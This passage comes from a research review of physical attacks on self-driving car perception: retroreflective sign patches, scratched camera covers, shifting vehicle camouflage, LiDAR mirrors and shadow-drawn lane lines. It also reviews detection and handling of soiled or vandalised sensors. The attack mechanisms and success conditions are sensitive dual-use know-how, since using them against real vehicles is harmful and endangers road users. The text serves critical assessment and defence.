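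For every attack that adds light to the scene, the daytime results come from shade, cloud or late afternoon, and nobody has shown that they carry over to a sign in full sun. Zhu and colleagues measured 2,000 lux in their daytime tests, Liu and colleagues about 2,200, and Sato and colleagues about 980. Direct sunlight on a sign exceeds 100,000 lux, according to Guo and colleagues, who found that the attack's effect weakened as they raised the light in the laboratory to around 15,000 lux. Brightness hardly matters for a sound trigger, since the blur does not depend on it.

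The choice of cameras limits what these experiments can show about both risk and safety. Zhu and colleagues used two smartphones, and Liu and colleagues used a dashcam, a webcam, a depth camera and a smartphone. Sato and colleagues tested two automotive cameras but had to remove the infrared filter from one. Yuan and colleagues used a production car's camera without its software. A success on one of these cameras proves that the physical mechanism is real, but it can't be used to estimate the share of vehicles at risk, because that share depends on stabilisation, shutter type, filters and exposure in cars that nobody sampled. A failure on one camera is equally weak evidence of safety, since the attacker could redesign the patch for that camera, as Liu and colleagues did four times.

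Yuan and colleagues analysed between 3,655 and 4,374 frames at each light level, but these frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames from one drive show nearly the same picture under the same light and usually give the same result. The number of separate drives, signs and days is a better guide to how far a percentage would hold elsewhere, and all of these experiments are small by that measure.

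## Experiments in which the surroundings supply the trigger

The attacks in the previous section all need a person or a powered device near the car when the error occurs. When headlights, sunlight or the car's own movement supply the trigger, the attacker can prepare the scene and leave. Nobody can then catch the attacker in the act or find a lamp or laser, and the attack can recur until someone removes the altered object. In *WIP*, a short work-in-progress paper from 2024, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues mention only one reason for the attacker to stay nearby, which is to watch what happens.

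An attacker who is not present cannot re-aim anything or correct for an unexpected camera. An attack's ability to transfer between recognition models and tolerate changes in viewing position therefore matters more here than it did for lasers and lamps.

### Patches that return the car's own headlights

Road signs are retroreflective so that they stay readable at night, and a car's camera sits close enough to the headlights to catch some of the reflected light. A patch that reflects differently from the rest of the sign therefore appears as a distinct shape in the image.

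The 2024 paper reports a small trial of this idea on a real stop sign, with 20 photographs from each position. In simulation, the detector missed the sign in every picture taken from 7 metres. With a real patch, it missed the sign in 50% of photographs at that distance, but it also missed it in 45% without the patch, so the patch made almost no difference. At 5 metres the patch had a clear effect, raising the miss rate from 15% to 90%.

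That simulation had treated every reflection as plain white. For the 2025 study, Tsuruoka and colleagues photographed reflective samples under headlights and fitted a computer model of the reflection to the photographs. A search program tried different positions and sizes for the patch on a simulated sign. The fitted model raised the success rate over the white assumption in seven of eight simulated comparisons, by 10 to 50 percentage points.

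The researchers also simulated patches of random size at random positions, which made the models misread or miss the sign in 0% to 24% of cases. Patches placed by the search succeeded at least 80% of the time in eight of the ten combinations of sign and model. The other two both involved a detector and the stop sign. One of these detectors missed the sign in at most 5% of cases, although a detector of the same type trained on different images missed it in 90% to 100%. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that the first detector was more robust because it had learned only two kinds of sign. An attacker who leaves a patch on a public road cannot know which kind of detector a passing car will use.

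The study did not test the dormant state separately, and the closest evidence is a series of outdoor measurements around sunset. The stop-sign patch succeeded in 41.5% of images at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux (about 20 minutes before sunset) and 100% at 530 lux. The speed-limit patch succeeded more than 90% of the time at up to 4,000 lux. Contrast with the white background probably explains the difference between the two patches, as it did for the infrared beam, and Tsuruoka and colleagues add that speed-limit signs resemble one another.

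The attack therefore depends on how bright the reflected headlights are compared with the light already on the sign, rather than on whether it is night. A tunnel or covered car park could also activate it at noon, and the speed-limit patch can be active when an inspector would still call it daylight.

For the driving tests, the researchers put a camera behind the windscreen of a car and drove towards the sign from 50 metres away at 5, 15 and 25 km/h, with five runs. They analysed the video with their own recognition models. The ranges below cover all three speeds:

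| Sign and model | Success at 35–50 metres | Success at 15–20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, detector | 94.7–100% | 44.5–73.5% |
| Stop sign, classifier | 87.2–98.6% | 28.0–78.2% |
| Speed-limit sign, detector | 100% | 100% |
| Speed-limit sign, classifier | 98.6–100% | 99.6–100% |

The study's main figure, at least 93.4% beyond 35 metres, applies to the runs at 5 km/h. At 25 km/h, the result for the stop-sign classifier was slightly below 93.4%.

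The laser and lamp experiments mostly covered only the last few metres before the sign. The patch works best farther out, where a car has to decide whether to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first reads a stop sign correctly at 20 metres must brake at nearly 5 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is hard but possible. The patch can therefore cause problems even if the software reads the sign correctly close up, but nobody tested it above 25 km/h.

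A stationary test may help to explain why the stop-sign attack weakens at close range. At 15 metres, the attack on the stop-sign classifier failed completely when the researchers raised the camera half a metre above the headlight or moved it a quarter of a metre to one side, but the attack on the stop-sign detector still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Seen from the sign, the angle between headlight and camera shrinks with distance, so the camera probably receives more of the reflected beam when the car is farther away. Tsuruoka and colleagues offer the related explanation that less light reaches the patch at steep angles. If camera position matters this much, vehicles with cameras mounted high above their headlights may be less vulnerable at short range.

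Transfer between models again depended on the sign. In simulation, a stop-sign patch designed for one detector succeeded 90% of the time against that detector and 55% against another, while the speed-limit patches succeeded every time against both. The attack also worked, though less often, on the built-in sign recognition of two production cars. Polarising filters on the headlight and camera largely suppressed the attack.

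### A scratch that turns lights into streaks

He and colleagues call their scratched-lens attack SLASH. The scratch scatters light mainly along one line. Because the camera focuses on the distant road, the scratch is far out of focus, and a bright point of light, such as a headlight or a glint of sun on bodywork, becomes a long, blurred streak. The scratch determines the line on which the streak lies, and the position of the light determines where along that line it falls. If the light comes from the car whose distance the software is estimating, the streak moves with that car from frame to frame.

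Software that estimates distance from a single picture infers it from clues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. A streak across the object disturbs these clues. The attacker decides whether the object should seem closer or farther away, and a search program then looks for a scratch that produces this error on average over a sequence of frames, since the scratch can't be adjusted later.

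He and colleagues first drew simulated streaks on 892 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings that includes LiDAR distances. They measured the change in the estimate as a share of the true distance:

shift = (estimate with scratch − estimate without scratch) / true distance

A negative shift makes the target seem closer. For comparison, they also simulated scratches at random positions. The average results for three models that estimate distance were:

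| Model | Time | Random scratches | Designed to look closer | Designed to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The paper's summary gives the largest shifts, 32% closer and 36% farther. These are measured from the model's normal estimate, which may already be wrong. At night and without any scratch, md4all placed vehicles 13.9% too far away on average. The shift of −32.4% therefore placed them about 18.5% closer than they really were, while the shift of +23.0% placed them about 37% too far away, which is more dangerous because the car may brake too late.

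Designed scratches caused larger shifts than random ones in every row of the table, but the margin was sometimes small. For MonoDepth2 at night, random scratches shifted the estimate by 7.8% and the "farther" design shifted it by 8.5% in the opposite direction. Positive and negative shifts cancel in the averages for random scratches, so individual random scratches may have larger effects than those figures. Accidental damage is evidently not always harmless, which would make it harder to prove that a particular scratch was deliberate.

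The attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles will appear in front of the camera. To test how much this weakens the attack, He and colleagues designed scratches on some scenes and evaluated them on others, with targets at similar distances and angles. The scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect. For md4all at night, the "farther" shift fell only slightly, from 31.2% to 28.2%, but the "closer" shift fell from 28.0% to 12.1%.

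Scratches designed for one distance model usually shifted the estimates of other models too, but the direction depended largely on the victim's model. MonoDepth2 and md4all tended to place the target closer, while DCPI-Depth placed it farther away. An attacker without a matching model can therefore expect to cause an error but can't reliably choose its direction.

The effect was much weaker on 3D detectors, which find an object and estimate its position in one step. The largest shifts for the three detectors tested were +8.5% and −7.5%, both at night, while random scratches caused shifts of at most 1.3%. He and colleagues suggest that these detectors are steadier because they have learned the typical sizes of vehicles. By day, though, the detectors lost 6% to 8% of the targets. Scratches designed for a distance model but applied to a detector barely changed the estimated distance, but they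 made the detector lose 13% to 52% of targets at night.

### What happened with the lights off

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other on a tripod, one with a scratched cover and the other with a clean cover. Both recorded the same scene, so the difference between their distance estimates showed the effect of the scratch. The team reused the scratches from the nuScenes experiments without adjusting them for the test site.

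In the main test, a car drove towards the cameras. The error was concentrated between about 15 and 30 metres and was largest near 20 metres. In the clearest case, by day, md4all's distance estimate rose from about 20 metres to about 26. At night, its estimate fell by a larger amount.

The researchers also recorded an approach with a scratched cover in place but the car's lights off. Averaged over the whole approach, the estimate changed by +0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for OVM3D, one of the 3D detectors. Neither camera lost the car in any frame.

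This measures the dormant state more directly than most studies of triggered patches do. Those studies usually count how often a model still gives the right label when the trigger is absent, but a patch can disturb a model considerably without changing the label. An estimated distance can change by any amount, so partial activation would show up as a small shift. A shift close to zero is therefore better evidence of dormancy than a run of correct labels.

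The measurement has limited precision because even two cameras with clean covers gave different distance estimates. By day, the estimates differed by up to about 1.5%, which is about as large as the −1.6%. At night, with the car's lights on, the average difference was −3.3% for md4all and −5.7% for OVM3D, probably because each camera captured the headlights at a slightly different angle. The test can't distinguish a harmless scratch from one that shifts distances by a percent or two, but a shift that small would rarely matter to a driving system.

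A more important limitation is that the control covers only a target with its lights off. On an ordinary road at night, some headlight or street lamp is nearly always in view, so the scratch may produce streaks in many frames, mostly where they do not affect the distance to any vehicle. The distances can therefore be correct while the pictures are visibly abnormal, and obstruction detection could pick up the streaks. He and colleagues say that other lights at their test site did not noticeably affect the attack, but that many lights can defeat it by covering the target with extra streaks.

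The shift was also strong only over a narrow range of angles. At night, with the car and cameras stationary, it reached +16.9% when the light came from 15 degrees off the camera's axis, but was much weaker at most other angles. By day it peaked at both 15 and 45 degrees, because sunlight can reflect off bodywork in several directions. When the headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the scratched camera lost the car in every frame and the clean one in 6.1%. On high beam, both cameras lost the car in every frame, so the scratch made no difference.

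A second camera did not necessarily help. A stereo camera calculates distance by comparing two views of the same scene. He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one side of a commercial stereo camera and left the other side clean. Where the streak crossed the picture, the camera reported a solid surface about 2 metres away, when the real surface was 21 metres away. This was a single demonstration in one fixed scene, but the error was far larger than any in the tests with one camera, and a false surface that close could make a car brake hard.

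None of these tests used a moving victim car. The scratches were on covers directly in front of the lens, and He and colleagues have not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where many production cars carry their forward camera. Their calculations show that the streak gets shorter as the damage moves away from the lens, so the results may not carry over to a scratched windscreen. At night, the trigger was mainly the target's headlights, so the results mostly concern vehicles facing the camera. The vehicle ahead in the same lane usually matters more for braking, but the camera sees its tail lights. Under the tested conditions, the attack persisted despite all the image-processing and retraining countermeasures that the researchers tried.

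### Camouflage that changes with the angle of view

A camera's viewing angle can also act as a trigger. *DARTS* (2018) described traffic signs that look different from different angles, so that a driver and a car's camera would see different pictures. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* applies a related idea to a whole vehicle. As the camouflaged vehicle and the victim vehicle move relative to each other, the victim's view of the fixed camouflage changes, and the error in its estimate of the camouflaged vehicle's position grows.

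Designers of camouflage attacks usually try to keep the error the same from every angle. Here the researchers wanted it to change steadily, because tracking software may discard a sudden jump but can accept a gradual drift as real movement. They worked with three consecutive frames. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the distances by which the detector misplaces the vehicle in the chosen direction, the search looks for the pattern that maximizes

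(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) − *λ* · [ (*d*₂ − *d*₁ − *s*)² + (*d*₃ − *d*₂ − *s*)² ]

The first part rewards large errors, and the second penalizes uneven growth in the error. Here *s* is the intended increase per frame and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The researchers chose the direction and *s* by searching for the false movement that would most disturb a planner. Further terms keep the vehicle's detected size, heading and confidence close to normal so that the detector keeps reporting a believable vehicle.

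The researchers used computer graphics to add the pattern to vehicles in 220 nuScenes scenarios and tested three camera-only detectors. The two largest groups, 120 scenarios in all, contained SUVs and saloon cars ahead and to the right of the victim, travelling the same way. For these groups, they tested each pattern on scenarios not used to design it. The average error grew from 0.12 metres in the first frame to 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. It increased from each frame to the next in 70.8% of samples.

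The half-metre position error grew when the researchers passed the detections to two combinations of tracking, prediction and planning software. The predicted path of the camouflaged vehicle moved by about 3 metres on average, and the planners braked hard in 55.3% and 62.2% of cases. In another example, the planner gave up an overtaking manoeuvre.

The paper's highest success rate, 87.5%, represents seven successes in a group of only eight scenarios with vans. The researchers designed the pattern for that group on the same scenarios they used to test it. They did the same for all ten of the smaller groups, where the success rate averaged 75.6%.

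"Hard braking" means a deceleration of at least 3 metres per second squared, a rate described as comfortable in the earlier stopping-distance example. Peak deceleration averaged 3.4 and 4.5 for the two software combinations, so a stricter threshold would probably lower the success rates noticeably. The researchers excluded scenes in which the other vehicle was already in the victim's path, but they do not report how often the planners braked in the same scenes without the camouflage. The images were also recorded in advance, so braking could not change the ones that followed.

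Whether this pattern has a dormant state at all is debatable. For one detector, the rates of hard braking fell from 57.5% and 65.0% to 35.0% and 51.7% when the researchers stopped selecting scenes for a large change in viewing angle. The viewing angle clearly matters, but much of the effect remained. The study has no equivalent of the lights-off test of the scratched lens, such as a test in which the victim follows the camouflaged vehicle at a constant angle.

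The attack also depends heavily on knowing the detector. On a detector that the pattern was not designed for, the average error in the third frame never exceeded 0.13 metres. No real vehicle has carried the pattern, so the study doesn't show how well it would work with dirt, reflections or imperfect printing. The researchers propose that an attacker could park such a vehicle and let others drive past. In the scenario-specific tests, however, the effect was stronger at low relative speeds, which suggests that the attack would work less well from a parked vehicle passed at speed than from one moving alongside the victim.

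### Choosing the victim and the moment

Two other attacks show how varied these triggers can be, though in both the attacker sends no signal. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used roadside mirrors to redirect a LiDAR's own pulses, so that the sensor recorded a nonexistent obstacle or missed a real one. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes how sunlight can form bright shapes within a shadow on the road, which lane-detection software detects as painted lines.

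| Attack | Vehicles affected | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retroreflective patch | Any susceptible car that approaches the sign with its headlights on | At dusk, at night and in other dim places |
| Scratched lens | Only the car with the scratch | When a suitable light appears at the right angle and distance |
| Camouflaged vehicle | Any susceptible car that passes it, or one that the attacker chooses to drive beside | While the two vehicles move relative to each other |
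| Roadside mirror | Any susceptible car with LiDAR that takes the expected path | At any hour until someone removes the mirror |
| Sunlight and shadow | Any susceptible car using that stretch of road | In clear weather, when the sun is in the right position |

When an attack is tied to a place, the attacker can choose the victim only by choosing the location. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of defences against mirror attacks, assumes an attacker who arranges the scene in advance but has no control over the victim's path, speed or LiDAR timing. Choosing the location may be enough on a private road or a fixed shuttle route, where the attacker knows which vehicle will come, but on a busy street the first victim could be anyone.

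Tsuruoka and colleagues tested the retroreflective patch with a second car behind or beside the victim, its headlights on, and the attack on the victim still succeeded every time. This shows that another car's headlights do not disrupt the attack. It does not support their conclusion that the patch affects only the intended vehicle. The patch would reflect the second car's headlights back towards that car's own camera, so the second car would presumably misread the sign too if its software were susceptible.

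An attacker who scratches a camera's lens cover knows which car will be affected, but cannot choose which other vehicle the camera will misjudge or whether the error will happen on an empty road or in heavy traffic. The attacker also needs unattended access to the car beforehand. However, the scratch can take effect repeatedly for as long as the cover stays in place.

The attacker can choose both only by driving the camouflaged vehicle. They can then pick a car and pull alongside it, but they have to be present, in a vehicle that witnesses and the victim's cameras can identify. If they leave the vehicle parked, it becomes another attack tied to a place.

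Triggers that recur naturally also help investigators. Someone who suspects that a sign or lens has been tampered with can drive the same car past the same place at the same hour, with the same lights on, and see whether the error returns. This test may not reproduce an error caused by a laser or a lamp, because the attacker may have taken the device away.

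## Dataset studies of how vehicles detect blocked, dirty or damaged sensors

Mud on a lens can cause the same errors as an attack and is far more common, so car makers and their suppliers developed obstruction detection for dirt, water and ice. Researchers have tested it mainly on collections of labelled images. People mark the dirt in thousands of images, software learns from most of them, and the researchers measure how well its output matches the marks on the rest. A good score shows that the software can find dirt that a person could see and outline, but only for the kinds of contamination in the collection. These tests do not measure how a car would respond.

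Even ordinary contamination can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. *VALISENS* (2025), which describes a cooperative driving system with several kinds of sensor, includes a road test of one object detector under three lens conditions. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections, was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the view.

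### From whole images to single pixels

Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019), in *SoilingNet*, gave the first formal definition of soiling detection. They worked at the car-parts supplier Valeo on surround-view cameras, which are mounted outside the car with no windscreen to protect them. They distinguished opaque soiling, which hides whatever is behind it, from transparent soiling, which blurs or distorts the scene but lets its colours through. The class depends on the effect on the image rather than the substance, so a heavy splash of water can count as opaque.

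The simplest detector is a neural network that classifies a whole image by whether it contains any opaque soiling and whether it contains any transparent soiling. This is enough to warn a driver, but it doesn't locate the soiling, and a car could still use the rest of an image that has mud in one corner. Uřičář and colleagues therefore also divided the image into square tiles and had the network classify each one.

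Uřičář and colleagues took every tenth frame from short recordings, which gave them 76,448 images, and outlined the dirt by hand. Using tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, the software found about 99% or more of the soiled tiles on all four cameras. But only 59% to 71% of the tiles it flagged were soiled, and on the front camera about four in ten flagged tiles were false alarms. The results for whole images are harder to interpret, because the researchers describe them as highly accurate, but the best version in their comparison of training methods had a detection rate of 58% and a false-positive rate of 14%.

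*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) is a public collection of surround-view camera images that includes 5,000 soiling images. These formed the first public dataset for soiling detection, and much of the later work depends on them. The baseline network scored 84.5% on a measure of how well predicted soiling types matched the labels.

Choosing one class per tile loses information. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, give the example of a tile that scores 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. A rule that picks the highest score labels the tile clean, although the three soiled classes add up to 53%. Their network instead estimates how much of each tile each class covers:

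coverage of a class = pixels of that class in the tile / all pixels in the tile

The four coverages add up to 1, and a cleaning system can respond to the soiled share directly. The estimates were typically wrong by about 10 percentage points. Estimating coverage is about ten times faster than labelling every pixel, which matters because the soiling software shares a small computer with the rest of the perception system.

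In Das and colleagues' published counts, the network labelled fewer than 1% of soiled tiles as clean and 9% of clean tiles as soiled. It was much worse at telling the types of soiling apart, and labelled only 58% of transparent tiles correctly. It often misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque soiling, and Uřičář and colleagues had found that motion blur was often mistaken for transparent soiling. These mistakes recur in predictable situations, such as on a motorway under a cloudy sky.

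In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained nine segmentation networks, which assign a class to each pixel, on the public WoodScape images. The best network labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly, against 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because Valeo trained TiledSoilingNet on a much larger private collection.

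The 6.6-point gap is also weak evidence of which network is better at finding dirt, because one evidently labels sixteen large tiles per image and the other labels every pixel. Beránek and colleagues describe the earlier tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, which would make them almost as fine as pixel labels. But Das and colleagues published counts for about 187,000 tiles, and just three one-megapixel images would contain more tiles than that if each were 4 by 4 pixels. The tiles evidently formed a grid of four rows and four columns across each image.

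| Study | What the software produces | Images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uřičář and colleagues | A soiling class for each 64-by-64-pixel tile | 76,448 | About 99% of soiled tiles found; 59–71% of flagged tiles really soiled |
| Yogamani and colleagues | The types of soiling in the whole image | 5,000 | 84.5% match with the labels |
| Das and colleagues | The coverage of each class in 16 tiles | 105,987 | 87.4% of tiles given the right main class |
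| Beránek and colleagues | A class for every pixel | 5,000 | 94.0% of pixels correct |

Beránek and colleagues' inspection of the dataset may be their more lasting contribution. WoodScape contains runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same scene, and its original split put frames from the same run in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore score well by memorising a particular smear. They made a new split that keeps each run together. They also found 685 images with clear labelling errors, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. Their own test set kept its original labels, so part of the 94.0% may come from matching incorrect labels.

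Images of real dirt on sensors are slow and expensive to collect and label, so researchers also generate them. Uřičář and colleagues trained a generative network to add soiling to clean pictures, which raised the detection rate for whole images from 55% to 58%. A later generator, DirtyGAN, improved soiling detection accuracy by 18%, according to *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025). In *Occluded nuScenes*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) added artificial dirt, water, scratches and WoodScape soiling patterns to the nuScenes recordings, and provided programs that degrade the LiDAR and radar data. They built the dataset to test how well perception works when sensors are obstructed, but it could also be used to test obstruction detectors.

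### Checks across time and between sensors

A single image doesn't always show whether a grey patch is mud on the lens or a wall beside the road, but a sequence of images often does. As the car moves, the wall shifts and changes size in the image, while dried mud stays in the same place. Software can record how much each part of the image changes over many frames and flag areas that stay nearly constant while their surroundings change. It has to ignore the car's own bodywork, which never moves in the image, and the method works poorly while the car is parked or facing an empty sky. Water is also difficult to detect this way. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) distinguishes dried mud, which keeps its position, from water and foam, which move across the lens.

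If a detector compares new images with a reference that it keeps updating from earlier ones, it will eventually treat a lasting obstruction as normal. The detector in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) avoids this by updating its reference only with frames that did not raise an alarm. It flags a sharp loss of fine detail together with a moderate change in brightness. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of footage without tampering.

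Ma and colleagues designed the detector for fixed surveillance cameras, where the background stays still, so the false-alarm result doesn't apply to a moving car. They list what it cannot find, including small or subtle covers. In one public video collection, the detector found 66.7% of the events it was designed for and 1.6% of the others.

Software can also check a camera against other sensors that cover the same area. If the LiDAR or a neighbouring camera detects a vehicle, the software can calculate where that vehicle should appear in the picture and look for it there. A single disagreement is weak evidence of a fault, since any detector sometimes misses things. Repeated disagreement in the same part of the picture suggests a problem with the lens. If the disagreement follows one object across the picture, the cause is more likely to be the object or the light falling on it. Traffic signs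 are harder to check this way because LiDAR can detect a board at the roadside but normally can't read it.

Many vehicles combine data from overlapping sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. The car then drives normally with less redundancy than its designers intended, and a second fault could have a much larger effect. To find the faulty sensor, a diagnostic system has to compare the sensors explicitly. The paper describes one that uses the radar as the reliable reference and looks for faults in the camera and the LiDAR, so it works only while the radar is working properly.

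They also found that the training data for such systems consist mostly of bad weather, with few examples of hardware, calibration or software faults. They therefore released a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to camera, LiDAR and radar recordings and label each affected frame. Researchers can use the labels to test whether a monitor identifies the faulty sensor as well as whether it raises an alarm. So far the toolkit includes visual examples but no detector scores.

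### Missing and very near LiDAR returns

Software can look for two effects of dirt on a LiDAR's window. The dirt blocks outgoing pulses and returning echoes, so points disappear from the affected directions. It also reflects some light straight back into the sensor.

Park, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, simulated dust on the cover of an automotive LiDAR and list cover contamination among the factors that can degrade its performance. Their measures include the number and intensity of points returned from a target. Missing points are ambiguous evidence of dirt because a clean, working sensor also receives no echo from the sky or a very dark surface. Missing points from the road just ahead of the car are better evidence, since that area should nearly always return some points.

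Reflections from very close to the sensor give more direct evidence of dirt. A US patent application, *Dirt Detector on a LIDAR Sensor Window* (2021), describes a sensor that measures how long each pulse takes to return and reports dirt if that time is below a threshold. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach a car 10 metres away and return, but less than one nanosecond to return from a window a few centimetres from the laser, so an echo that early is unlikely to come from the road.

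*Development of technology to distinguish contaminants using LiDAR near-field point cloud* (Kim, 2026) goes further by identifying the contaminant. The method uses twelve features of the near echoes to distinguish eight types of contamination, based on more than 22,000 kilometres of driving in the United States. This would allow a cleaning system to choose a suitable treatment. At least one commercial LiDAR already reports how blocked its window is in each direction, according to a user's forum post, *Documentation for the window and bloom fields in lidar packets*. The user had planned to discard every point with a blockage value above zero, but found the value was never zero. Evidently a working window also returns some light, so the software needs a threshold, and thin contamination could fall below it.

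The near-return check may also help against the physical removal attack described earlier, which relies on false echoes so close to the sensor that it discards them. A sensor that checked those echoes before discarding them might detect sudden "dirt" in the direction of the missing obstacle. The diagnosis would be wrong, but it would still give the car a reason to slow down.

### What an alarm sets off

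The usual first response is to clean the sensor. The system that Uřičář and colleagues describe sprays warm water on the lens, and some systems add a blast of air to remove the drops. The water tank is small, so false alarms waste water that the car may need later. If a flagged area looks the same after two washes, it is probably damage or something stuck to the lens, and somebody should inspect it.

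If cleaning doesn't help, a driver-assistance system can warn the driver that its functions are less reliable. A more automated car has to adapt by itself, for example by giving less weight to detections in the soiled part of the image, driving more slowly, switching off certain functions or stopping in a safe place.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, proposes a way to choose among these responses. A network examines one image and estimates the severity *s* of twelve problems, including fog, glare, blur and lens occlusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula combines the estimates into one health score:

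health = (1 − *s*₁)^*e*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*e*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*e*₁₂

The exponent *e* is larger for problems that Aher considers more dangerous. Lens occlusion has the largest, 1.84, and image compression the smallest, 0.76. An occlusion of severity 0.25 therefore reduces the health score to 0.59 on its own, and compression of the same severity only to 0.80. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe problem lowers the score substantially even when the other eleven values are good. A score of at least 0.9 means normal operation. Between 0.6 and 0.9 the car might leave a longer gap or check the camera against other sensors, and below 0.6 it might ask the driver to take over or begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop. Aher stresses that each type of vehicle would need its own thresholds.

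In tests with artificial degradation, seven of the twelve problems eventually reduced an object detector's performance by a fifth or more, and each time the score fell below 0.8 first. Aher calls the gap between these two points "lead time", but it measures severity rather than time, so it doesn't show how much warning a driver would get. The monitor also warned about the other five problems, which never reduced performance that much, so some of its early warnings may reflect a tendency to warn about any problem. On real images of fog, rain and snow, it recognised the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, but Aher did not test it on real dirt.

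Actual vehicles respond less consistently than such a scheme suggests. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a 2025 report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues tested driver-assistance features with degraded sensors. Sometimes a feature shut down, sometimes it performed worse, and sometimes nothing changed. Where nothing changed, another sensor may have compensated, or the degradation may have been too slight to matter.

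### How long to wait before acting

Most of these detectors judge one frame at a time, and a camera produces a great many frames. Suppose that a designer has a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames, and that the camera records 30 frames a second:

false flags per hour = 30 × 3,600 × 0.01 = 1,080

No car could wash its lens or alert its driver 1,080 times an hour. The 1% rate is also optimistic, given the 14% false-positive rate in the comparison of training methods for SoilingNet. The obvious remedy is to act only when the flag persists, for example for three seconds (90 frames). If errors were independent between frames, the probability of false flags in 90 consecutive clean frames would be 0.01 to the power of 90, which is effectively zero.

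The drawback is a three-second delay, during which a car travelling at 90 km/h covers 75 metres. The delay hardly matters for dust that has built up over a week, but it matters a great deal when a splash of mud covers the lens at once.

Requiring 90 consecutive flags would also be too strict. If the software recognised real dirt in 95% of frames, and the frames were independent, only about 1% of three-second periods would have a flag in every frame. It would be better to require a flag in, say, half of the 90 frames. Independent errors would produce about one false flag, well below the threshold of 45, while real dirt would produce about 85 flags.

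However, neighbouring frames are too alike to be independent, which is why Das and colleagues kept only every fifteenth frame for their dataset. If a cloud looks like opaque soiling in one frame, it will probably look the same in the next 89. In the worst case, the 1,080 false flags could come in twelve unbroken runs of 90 frames, and the car would raise twelve false alarms an hour despite the three-second rule. Similarly, if the software misses a smear once, it is likely to keep missing it for as long as the light stays the same.

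Requiring a fault signal to persist before acting on it removes brief, random errors but not errors with a lasting cause. To estimate the real number of false alarms, a designer has to count separate alarms over many hours of continuous driving in varied weather, which most image datasets don't include. The designer can reduce the risk of waiting by having the car respond in stages, leaving a longer gap after half a second and starting the washer or a handover only after three seconds.

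The delay also favours attacks with a short trigger. Many of the highest scores in the laser and sound experiments were measured over the best 50 frames, or 1.7 seconds. Even if an obstruction detector flagged all of those frames, a three-second rule would discard the flags as noise.

### Restoring the picture after vandalism

Spraying paint on a camera is a deliberate act, even without a carefully designed pattern. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) describes a system that detects such vandalism and tries to repair the image. For training and testing, the researchers placed artificial obstructions over 10% to 30% of 5,000 driving images, using five simple arrangements such as scattered specks, squares and bands.

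Choudhry and Das's software told vandalised images from clean ones with 97% accuracy and identified the arrangement of the obstructions with 99% accuracy. It also located the covered area well. A program drew all the obstructions according to a few rules, and the test images followed the same rules as the training images, which makes the high scores less impressive. Choudhry and Das acknowledge that wet paint, smeared mud and translucent film have different textures and edges from the drawn obstructions.

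The repair results are more informative. They ran an object detector on 500 clean images and counted how many of its detections survived vandalism and each kind of repair:

| Treatment of the vandalised image | Original detections still found | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | None |
| Copying the missing part from an aligned clean image | 96.7% | 0.8 ms |
| Filling the gap with a trained repair network | 66.7% | 170 ms |
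| Filling the gap from neighbouring pixels | About 61% | 8 ms |
| Filling the gap with an image generator | 33.9% | 8.6 s |
| Smoothing with a median filter | 21.4% | 0.3 ms |

Every treatment except copying either helped a little or did harm. The image generator, which was tested on all the arrangements except the scattered specks, produced plausible scenery but left out real objects and added ones that weren't there. It also took so long that a car at 25 metres a second would travel 215 metres before the repaired picture was ready. Two of the methods that fill gaps from neighbouring pixels made the picture look much closer to the original but recovered hardly any detections, so visual similarity is a poor guide to whether a repair is safe.

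Copying worked because Choudhry and Das had a clean version of the same image. A car with paint on its lens has only older frames, taken from a different position. Shifting the clean image by 2 pixels reduced the share of detections from 96.7% to 80.2%, and shifting it by 20 pixels removed almost all of the benefit.

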